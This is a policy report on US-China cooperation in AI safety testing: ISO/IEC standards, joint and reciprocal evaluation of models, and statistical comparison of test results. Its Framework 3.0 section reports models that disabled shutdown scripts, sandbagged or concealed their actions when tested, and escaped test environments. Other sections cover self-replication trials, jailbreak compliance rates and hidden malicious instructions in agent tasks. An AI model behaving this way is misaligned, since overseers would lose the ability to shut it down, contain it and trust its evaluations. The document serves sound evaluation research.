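The Geneva meeting led to no visible change in how either country tests models. This is only weak evidence against methods exchanges, because the delegations discussed policy and there is no sign that they compared protocols. The present dialogue has produced no results to judge.

The best evidence would come from comparing test reports that CAICT and CAISSI published before the exchange with those they published a year after it. A researcher could count how many reports in each group state the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, the uncertainty in the score and how testers divided the tasks. An improvement alone would prove little, because the Network's guidance is public and a Chinese institute could have adopted it without the exchange.

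Shared arbitrary choices would be stronger evidence that a meeting had influenced how institutes test. Institutes that had never spoken might both begin to report the number of attempts, because any careful tester should. They would be less likely to both settle on five attempts and count crashed runs as failures. If those choices appeared in both countries' reports soon after a meeting, the meeting would be the most likely cause. Officials could make this check possible by publishing any conventions they agree on.

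The American side of the comparison may be impossible for now, since CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why their institutes should report in a common format if CAISI doesn't report at all.

For the incident channel, the two governments could publish a shared definition of a serious incident, name the offices that receive alerts, and run a drill with an invented case. The drill would show whether staff on both sides classify the same facts the same way, without revealing anything about a real model. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, an early chance to name those offices.

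## International standards committees

Governments that want common testing terms can work through an existing committee that writes them, where China and most Western countries already vote. The committee, SC 42, is the joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards for industry. China has belonged to it from the start, and the first meeting took place in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024).

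A Chinese tester needs no new permission from Western governments to help write an international testing standard. The legal obstacles are also smaller than for other forms of cooperation, because American export rules make an exception for standards work and China's draft rules would grant automatic licenses for it.

### How SC 42 writes a standard

Each country takes part through one national body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) or the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). Participating members vote on drafts, while observing members may only comment. ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, chairs the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO. ISO's rules require the secretariat and the chair to act neutrally, and the United States has only one vote.

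A text usually goes through five steps:

1. A national body proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must name experts to work on it.
2. A working group writes a draft. Its experts speak for themselves, not for their countries, and settle disagreements by consensus.
3. The national bodies send comments, and the working group responds to them.
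4. The national bodies vote on the final draft.
5. ISO and IEC publish the text, which companies and governments may use or ignore.

Most of the AI testing texts are technical specifications, a lighter kind of standard for fields that are still changing. A specification passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it. If 36 countries voted, 24 would have to approve, so a country would need 12 allies to block the text. Neither China nor the United States can pass or block a text alone.

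SC 42 holds a full meeting twice a year. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the April 2026 meeting in Singapore, including delegations from the United States, Britain and China, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Between meetings, Chinese experts can read and debate working drafts, which an observer at the International Network could rarely do.

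### The testing standards in 2026

SC 42 is writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. In 2022 it published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard for AI terms, and it has since worked on an amendment for generative AI.

| Text | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI terms and concepts | published in 2022 |
| 42119-2 | overview of AI testing | published in November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | verification and validation | final draft in 2026 |
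| 42119-7 | red teaming | approved project, still listed as such in August 2026 |
| 42119-8 | quality of generative AI that turns text into text | approved project with a first draft by June 2026 |

Verification and validation means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. ISO (2026) covers approaches including formal methods (mathematical proof), simulation and evaluation. The final draft appears to be a second version, which usually means the first drew substantial comments.

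Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teaming text will define terms, help testers choose objectives and kinds of attack, and describe how to plan and run an exercise. SC 42 is writing it with the subcommittee for software engineering, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards body DIN.

China's part in these texts is hard to trace because ISO doesn't publish how each country votes on a draft, and its public project pages don't name the editors. Chinese experts have led other SC 42 work, including a standard on knowledge engineering published in 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reports that at one meeting of JTC 1, the parent committee, China won approval for a new group on brain-inspired computing, led by a Chinese expert, and for the revision of a smart-city standard. These examples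 don't show that China shaped the testing series.

### From Singapore's proposal to a draft

The text on generative AI shows how a national method becomes an international one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had built a testing toolkit and a starter kit for checking the safety and reliability of applications built on language models, and it drew on both when Singapore proposed the standard to SC 42.

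BSI, the British national body, posted the proposal and its scope as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. By June 2026 the members had approved the project and a working group had prepared a draft, according to ISO. The approved scope is word for word the one that Singapore proposed. Chinese and Western bodies have therefore accepted, or at least not blocked, the ideas that red teaming is a way to assess the quality of generative AI, that quality includes safety, and that a standard should cover how to interpret and document results. The International Network's first guidance left out red teaming and interpretation, so China is helping to write a text on two subjects for which the Network doesn't yet have one.

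The members have finished the overview of AI testing, which ISO released as a final draft for a vote in May 2025 and published that November (ISO, 2025). It applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers who follow it start from the risks when choosing their methods (ISO, 2025). An evaluator of a bank's chatbot, for example, might list leaked account details and bad financial advice as risks, and then choose a test for each. China issued its own edition of the older series in 2020, so many Chinese software testers already know its vocabulary.

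The overview sets out how to plan tests, but it doesn't make scores comparable, because two institutes could follow it and still give the same model different numbers of attempts. SC 42 would need to use the generative AI text, whose scope already includes documentation, to require institutes to state the number of attempts.

### TC260 and Framework 3.0

The Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 is SAC/TC28/SC42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, runs its secretariat. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended the committee's meetings in December 2025, according to SESEC (2026).

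A different committee, TC260, writes China's cybersecurity standards and its best-known document on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The internet regulator supervises this work and, Geopolitechs argues, uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence over AI without passing new binding laws. TC260 released the third version on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the regulator's own technical centers among the drafters. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, puts the total at 26 organizations.

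TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. Citing industry reports, it describes models that:

- edited or disabled a shutdown script in order to keep working;
- noticed that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done to get a better evaluation;
- broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores.

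TC260 concludes that such behavior calls into question whether safety evaluations work. American developers share this worry. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report uses "evaluation awareness" for a model recognizing that it is being tested and "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance.

The framework is guidance, not binding law, as Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, but later standards draw on it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second version as a roadmap for standards. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told the outlet that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

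TC260 overlaps in practice with SC 42's Chinese mirror committee. TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI lists CESI first among its drafters, who also include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the industry ministry's information security center. An idea in the framework can therefore reach SC 42 through people who work on both.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

That information security center, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building a safety benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the center published a notice on July 13 inviting companies and experts to help, with applications due the next day. The center thinks existing frameworks can't meet complex governance needs and wants a standard testing platform for industry.

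The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will look for fabricated answers, data leaks and jailbreaks by combining human oversight with automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks.

The center plans to test for 31 risks in five categories. It probably took this list from China's national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI, which also lists 31 risks in five categories and is available in English as CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. The first category is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

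If the center uses that list, its benchmark will give Western evaluators little information about the dangers in Framework 3.0. A model could pass all 31 checks and still hide its hacking ability from testers. The center may add tests for these dangers later, since it was still recruiting helpers when TC260 was finishing the framework.

### Which terms carry over

The Chinese and international texts share many terms, but the terms do not always mean the same thing in both. The framework's English version helps because it shows which English words TC260 chose.

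| Term | International text | Framework 3.0 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| robustness | keeping up performance under any circumstances | weak when interference causes errors or worse performance | close |
| explainability | people can understand the main factors behind a result | weak when reasoning is opaque and errors are hard to trace | close |
| bias | a systematic difference in treatment, not always unfair | a source of unfair or discriminatory results | partial |
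| safety | one part of quality, in 42119-8 | covers quality defects, illegal content and cut-off supplies | poor |
| deceiving evaluators | no term in ISO/IEC 22989 | a named risk | missing |

"Safety" is the hardest term to translate. SC 42's text on generative AI treats safety as part of quality, while TC260 treats quality problems such as fabricated answers as part of safety. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can interrupt the supply of chips and software. "Value alignment" in the ministry's benchmark could also mislead readers, because Western researchers usually use "alignment" for whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, while Chinese regulators also expect a model's answers to respect official values.

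SC 42 could add a term for deceiving evaluators to the red-teaming text, which already includes definitions. The drafters would have to decide whether intent matters. TC260 describes a model that underperforms to get a better evaluation, while Anthropic's account also includes models that humans have instructed to underperform. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of cyber tasks, then 65 percent after retraining. The model may have held back, its developer may have told it to, or the first testers may have elicited its abilities poorly. If a Chinese report called all three "deception", an American reader might think that a company had cheated when its evaluator had only written bad prompts.

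### Low risk and slow progress

Like protocols, and for the same reasons, standards work carries little of the four risks of sharing evaluation methods. Even the red-teaming text will give general guidance that doesn't depend on a particular technology. An expert could still reveal something by using an unpublished example to defend a comment, and both Chinese and American companies send people to these meetings.

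SC 42 works much more slowly than the developers whose models evaluators test. It registered the red-teaming project in April 2025, and Germany's standards body still listed the project at the same early stage 16 months later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in that time. The generative AI text builds on the unfinished red-teaming text, so a delay to the red-teaming text could delay the generative AI text too.

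Chinese committees are writing domestic standards faster than SC 42 is writing international ones. SAC's *GB/T 45288.2* (2025), a national standard on how to measure large models' understanding and writing, took effect in February 2025, nine months before SC 42 published its overview. TC260 issued a practice guide on using AI agents safely in July 2026 and a draft on developing them in September. None of the 42119 texts in the table is specifically about agents. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base mandatory technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. If SC 42 has no suitable standard when China finishes its agent standard, China will have more freedom to write its own method into law, which foreign companies selling agents there would then have to follow.

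SC 42 can limit the harm from the delays in its process by standardizing things that change slowly, such as the definition of an attempt and the list of facts a report must include. Task sets and attack techniques would be out of date before members voted on them.

### Whose firms benefit

Governments use standards to help their own companies. In 2003 China ordered makers of wireless devices to use WAPI, a Chinese encryption method, which foreign companies would have had to get from a short list of Chinese firms. China suspended the order in 2004 after American protests, then proposed WAPI to ISO and IEC as an international standard. Their national members rejected it in 2006 and chose a rival method that American companies supported. China accused the rival's backers of unfair tactics.

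Both governments still treat standards as industrial policy. The American evaluator's mandate on standards reflects this. A Chinese government guide translated by CSET sets "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" as the goal of its standards work, which includes promoting Chinese standards abroad. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, accused unnamed countries of monopolizing industry standards to hold back others, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). He plainly meant the United States.

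Such favoritism seems to be the exception in the AI testing series so far. WAPI would have helped Chinese firms because every manufacturer would have needed their technology, but reporting the number of attempts doesn't require buying anything from a Chinese or American company. Singapore proposed the text on generative AI, and the published overview extends a software-testing series that predates the current rivalry. Other countries can also stop a government that pushes too hard for its own companies, as the WAPI vote showed.

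Testing standards could still favor one side in less obvious ways. Requiring developers to be able to repair every copy of a model would hurt China's open-weight companies, while requiring that outsiders be able to inspect a model's safeguards would hurt American companies that keep their models closed. Framework 3.0 criticizes both kinds of model on these grounds, so TC260 at least isn't presenting China's preferred kind as the safe one. Private groups have interests too. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, is helping draft the generative AI text and reports that the verification and validation text cites its benchmarks as examples.

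ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reports that in October 2024 it approved a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to write guidance for certifying AI systems, and appointed a Swiss co-convenor. Once governments or customers require certificates, companies would have a direct financial reason to fight over how testers measure safety.

Outsiders can't yet check how often national bodies push for their own firms, because SC 42 doesn't publish members' comments or votes. Publishing the comments after each text comes out would let researchers count how many would have helped the commenter's own industry. Tracking where China takes its proposals would also help. Framework 3.0 calls for closer alignment of technical standards and names WAICO, the organization China founded in Shanghai, as a platform for cooperation. If WAICO began writing its own testing standards, its members could adopt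 methods on which no G7 or EU country had voted.

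## Joint testing of open-weight models

Two evaluators who have agreed on terms and reporting rules may still score the same model differently. They can check by testing the same open-weight model. A Chinese institute and a British one would each run their own copy, so neither would have to give the other access to its systems.

Task sets and elicitation methods remain as sensitive as in any other exchange, so the two institutes would use published tasks rather than share their private ones. The model may have seen the published tasks in training, which could distort a measure of how dangerous it is. This matters much less for checking whether the two teams' measurements agree, because both are testing the same model on the same tasks.

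### Making sure both sides hold the same model

The institutes can confirm that they downloaded identical files by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. A checksum changes if any part of the file changes. But identical files can still behave differently, because many companies store each parameter with fewer digits to save memory when they run a model, which can make the model slightly worse.

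For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers downloaded the weights and ran them on servers they controlled. They chose a reduced 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve it to its own customers. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also used a short prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to format its answers. Without it, the mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. A Chinese partner could safely share details like these.

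Large models also need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, which take up about 2 terabytes at one byte each. An institute would need at least 15 Nvidia H200 chips to hold the model in memory. American export controls limit China's access to such chips, and using Chinese chips instead would add another possible cause of different scores. A first joint test would be easier with a model like Google's Gemma 2, whose 27 billion parameters fit on a single chip.

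### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network has run three joint tests, the last in two parts.

| Test | Models | Who ran it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore | school mathematics, reading, 14 languages |
| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Singapore, with checks by Japan and Australia | safeguards in 10 languages |
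| Third, 2025: leaks and fraud | one closed, one open-weight, both unnamed | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | agents in 9 languages |
| Third, 2025: cyber | two open-weight, both unnamed | Britain, the EU, Australia | 119 hacking exercises |

The first joint test was a trial run before the Network's opening meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly and recorded every choice they made. On a set of school word problems, the model first scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8 percent in the British test and 96.4 percent in the American one, although the American and Singaporean teams had shown it the same eight worked examples.

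The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text each team let the model write. A model that runs out of space before it states its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, more than the two teams' stated margins combined (0.6 and 0.5), so the teams had probably not removed every difference between their tests.

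A reading test produced a larger gap, for a different reason. Some of its questions had no answer in the text, to test whether the model would invent one. The model scored 73.3 for the British team, which gave basic instructions; 77.5 for Singapore, which added four examples; and 82.7 for the Americans, who spent more time on detailed instructions. None of the three friendly institutes had made a mistake, but they had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, and their scores for the same published model differed by more than nine points.

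No American institute took part in the two later tests. A US-China joint test would therefore require the American evaluator to resume joint testing, which it last did with the Network in 2024.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in which members translated over 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in languages such as Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Singapore's institute ran the models in every language. Australia repeated the Mandarin runs and Japan the Japanese ones on slightly different set-ups. Human annotators and a third model then judged the answers. Safeguards in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English level and were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Mandarin, models sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

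Australia staffed its share of the work with people from a national research agency, a university and three private groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). CnAISDA could assemble a team from its member institutions in the same way, so it could take part without testers of its own.

The third test was much harder to run, because the models had to act as agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that members gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. Some tasks asked for help with a crime. Others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction. Averaged over the languages, the closed model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the open-weight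 model in about 23 percent.

Several things went wrong between the teams:

- Some translators changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to recognize it, so the tool failed.
- Annotators disagreed about which tasks were malicious, for example whether a model may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.
- The two models that served as judges disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient than the humans but stricter in Mandarin.
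- The Canadian team put the closed model's English pass rate at 57 percent and the French team put it at 60, with no explanation of the difference.

The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, also found that a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Both models often began a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

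About a fifth of the tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had published. The Network was already using Chinese test questions while no Chinese institute could help decide how to score the answers.

In the cyber part, the British, EU and Australian teams gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each exercise and changed one setting at a time. Most changes mattered less than the teams expected. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) produced almost no extra successes. The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off. Later testers can use these findings to choose their settings, although stronger models might well benefit from a bigger token budget.

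Faults in the test environment also caused failures. In one exercise the model had to fetch a file from the internet, but its virtual machine couldn't reach the address, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. If a Chinese team had run the first exercise on machines with working internet access, it might have succeeded where the others failed, and either side could have mistaken that for a difference in skill.

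Seah and colleagues also seem to have mixed up two of their models. Their detailed results show Model E getting worse as they raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, but their summary attributes this to Model F. Friendly teams can settle a slip like this by email, but between rivals it could easily lead to an accusation.

### Comparing results task by task

Two teams will rarely get the same score, so they need a way to tell a real difference from luck. Suppose AISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory each run the same open-weight model once on the same 200 published tasks. The model solves 104 in AISI's run and 120 in Shanghai's.

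If the teams treat the two runs as separate samples, they compare 52 percent with 60 percent. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 10 points. The 8-point gap falls within that range, and the teams might accept the results as consistent and stop investigating.

But the runs are not separate samples, because both teams used the same tasks. The institutes can sort the tasks by who solved them:

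| | Shanghai's run solved it | Shanghai's run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's run solved it | 90 | 14 | 104 |
| AISI's run failed | 30 | 66 | 96 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The 156 tasks on which the runs agree don't help to show which set-up got more out of the model. The other 44 do. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of those 44 tasks would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 22 and 22. The actual split is 14 and 30. McNemar's test, which statisticians use for paired results like these, squares the difference between the two numbers and divides by their sum:

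(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 ≈ 5.8

Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value of 5.8 or higher about 2 percent of the time, so the teams should conclude that their set-ups differ. The comparison of separate samples missed the difference because the tasks vary so much in difficulty.

The institutes can also look for the cause in the 44 tasks that only one side solved. They shouldn't read much into any single task, because models are erratic. In the Network's cyber test, about half the exercises in the easier set were solved on some of the ten attempts but not on others. Of the 30 tasks that only Shanghai's run solved, perhaps 14 were luck, since the other side's run also solved 14 that Shanghai's did not. The teams could rerun all 44 tasks ten times each and study those that one side solves nearly every time and the other never does. If those tasks all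 need long answers, the teams would suspect a token limit, and if they all involve a download, they would check the network connection.

For this comparison, each institute needs to share only a column of 200 ones and zeros. It is hard to see how anyone could misuse that when the tasks and the model are published. The test assumes that the tasks are independent, so 20 versions of one puzzle shouldn't count as 20 tasks. A low value shows only that 200 tasks weren't enough to tell the set-ups apart, not that they are identical.

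### Tests that each side already runs alone

Western institutes have tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025, and their results don't always agree with one another or with the developers' own.

| Tester | Chinese model | What they tested | About as good as | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
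| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | under 7 months |

(The Opus models are Anthropic's and the GPT models OpenAI's. The gap is the time between the two releases.)

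The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They estimated that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. They note that they made no special effort at elicitation, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than on the short tasks and fell below a model released seven months earlier.

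British and American testers thus both found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, mostly using different tasks. This is good evidence, and better than a joint test with identical tasks would have provided, because any flaws in shared tasks would affect both teams' results.

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree much more, mainly about which tasks should count. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a badly configured copy of the model is unlikely to explain the disagreement. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks before testing, and two of them were not public. DeepSeek reported results on benchmarks it had selected itself.

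CAISI uses a method from school testing to combine its results. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). On the published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 20 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 78 percent of the time. The reliability of the ability figures depends on the choice of tasks, and neither DeepSeek nor CAICT can inspect the private ones.

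The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real browser flaws that a model must learn to exploit, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Both this assessment and the GLM-5.2 report came out after the reported June halt in CAISI's model assessments.

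A Chinese institute could check only the Chinese models' scores in this comparison. It can run Kimi K3 on ExploitBench itself, but the American and British institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which only the developers can arrange. The two institutes do not explain why GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24 on ExploitBench in the joint assessment when CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4, plus or minus 0.9.

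Chinese researchers test Western models too. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to make working copies of themselves. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and the researchers announced that AI had crossed a red line. In April 2025 AISI published its own self-replication tests and concluded that current models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though they could complete many of the steps.

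Fudan and AISI tested different models and meant different things by replication. The models Fudan tested started on a machine that already held their files, with an agent program to help them. AISI also tested whether a model could obtain money, computers and its own weights. Llama 3.1 70B is still available to anyone, so the two teams could run both sets of tests on it and find out how much of their disagreement comes from their different definitions of replication.

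The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader study in July 2025, covering American and Chinese models and risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. It concluded that no model had crossed its red lines, though many had reached its early-warning level on some risks. Agent-SafetyBench, from a Tsinghua team, tested 16 models from both countries and found that none behaved safely in more than 60 percent of cases. Universities and laboratories produced most of these studies. China has no published equivalent of CAISI's series of reports on a rival's models.

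Chinese replies to the Western tests have been sparse. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek include the company's published claims but no response from the company. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek's researchers had published their own safety tests in *Nature*, rating R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the company's external filters running. CAISI tested a later version of R1 against newer American models, so both accounts could be accurate.

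When several governments restricted the use of DeepSeek that February, China's foreign ministry had objected to what it called politicizing trade and technology and stretching the idea of national security. A Chinese institute could reply more usefully by rerunning CAISI's public benchmarks and publishing the differences.

### How measurement institutes do it

Countries that distrust each other already compare measurements routinely. NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology both belong to a 1999 arrangement under which national measurement institutes recognize one another's work, based on regular comparisons. One laboratory writes a protocol and typically sends an object, such as a steel block of a certain length, from institute to institute. Each institute measures it and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's.

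If one institute's result looks wrong, the coordinating laboratory may ask the institute to check for numerical errors, without revealing the size or direction of the discrepancy. If the institute finds no error, the result stands. A public database then lists how far each institute's result was from an agreed reference value.

Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of physics instead of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, so any measurement institute with the right equipment can establish it independently. Seven laboratories, including the American and Chinese institutes, compared their results and found that they did not agree closely enough for each country to rely on its own. They published the differences, naming each laboratory, and since 2021 the world has used a consensus value while the institutes work on their equipment.

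AI evaluators could also adopt the rule that each team reports its results before seeing the others'. In the Network's first test, Singapore's team corrected its score after seeing the other teams' scores. The Network, to its credit, published both figures, but teams that look for errors only when they disagree will stop looking once they agree, even if all of them are wrong. AISI and a Chinese institute could instead send their results to Singapore's institute on the same day, publish them unchanged, and add corrections later with the reason for each.

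Measurement institutes often take a weighted average of their results as the reference value, because an error is as likely to be too high as too low. This doesn't transfer well to testing dangerous abilities, where errors such as bad prompts, broken tools and short time limits mostly lower the score. If AISI gets 20 percent and a Chinese institute gets 45 percent on the same cyber tasks, the right conclusion is usually that the model can score 45 percent, provided that it hadn't seen the answers in training. The average, 32.5 percent, would understate its ability.

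### Older models, propaganda and late warnings

Open-weight models are suitable for joint testing even though they trail the best closed models, because the purpose is to compare the evaluators, and an older model works as well as a new one for that. British and American figures put the lag at 4 to 8 months, and many of the worst dangers should appear first in closed models. China has a stronger reason to object. America's best models are closed, so a joint test of open-weight models would examine China's best work and nothing comparable from the United States. The institutes could test one open-weight model from each country, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which would look fairer, but American institutes would still know more about China's frontier than Chinese institutes would about America's.

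Governments can also turn results into propaganda, as the US did when CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Commentators can read too much into results too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. The outlet argued that Kimi K3's weak hacking scores support the accusation, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and so Fable's answers would have taught Kimi little about hacking. That is possible, but a developer that hadn't trained its model to hack would get the same scores.

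The Network hides which model got which score, so the scores can't be used for boasting. Vij and colleagues name their two models but don't match them to the results, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs. But outsiders can't reproduce the scores either, and reproducibility is the main reason to use a published model. Rivals would do better to name the model and publish the full table of tasks solved and failed. Lutnick could still have made his statement, but a Chinese institute could have answered it with the same table.

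The most serious objection is that a joint finding of danger would come too late, because nobody can recall published weights. A warning would still help people who defend computer networks. It could also influence the developer's next release, and a finding signed by both AISI and CAICT would be harder for either government to dismiss than one signed by AISI alone.

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights were due to be released. But the testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. A Chinese institute might have persuaded the company to hand over the weights early, or to delay their release until the tests were finished.

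## Reciprocal testing of each side's own frontier models

Joint tests cover only models that anyone can download, so they leave out most American frontier models (a developer's most capable models) and unreleased Chinese models. In reciprocal testing, each country tests its own models under a jointly agreed protocol and shares the results, but not the models, with the other.

As a result, neither side can repeat the other's test. Two teams with copies of the same open-weight model can trace a disagreement task by task. In a reciprocal test, only CAISI would have the American model and only CAICT the Chinese one, so each would have to decide whether to believe the other's report.

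The United States and China have announced no reciprocal testing arrangement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September have no enforcement or verification mechanism. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries share approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Reciprocal testing would go further, because the two governments would exchange findings as well as methods.

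### A round of testing, step by step

Suppose the two governments agreed to report how well their newest models can break into computer networks. A round would have five steps:

1. The testers agree on a protocol, including the models to test.
2. Each side commits to its model and its tasks before testing, by publishing a checksum of the files.
3. Each side runs the test at home.
4. Each side reports how many attempts succeeded on every numbered task.
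5. Each side checks part of the other's report.

Using identical tasks would make the results easy to compare, but sharing hacking tasks could help a rival train its own models, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns. The two sides could instead share one set of harmless tasks and each write its own dangerous tasks from a common description, though scores on the dangerous tasks would then be only roughly comparable.

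Publishing checksums of the tasks and the model before testing prevents an institute from dropping, unnoticed, the tasks on which its model looked most dangerous, or from claiming afterwards that it tested another version. The checksums reveal nothing useful about the model. The institute could still choose a less dangerous model from the start, so the protocol has to specify which models must be tested, for example every model that a company intends to release within three months.

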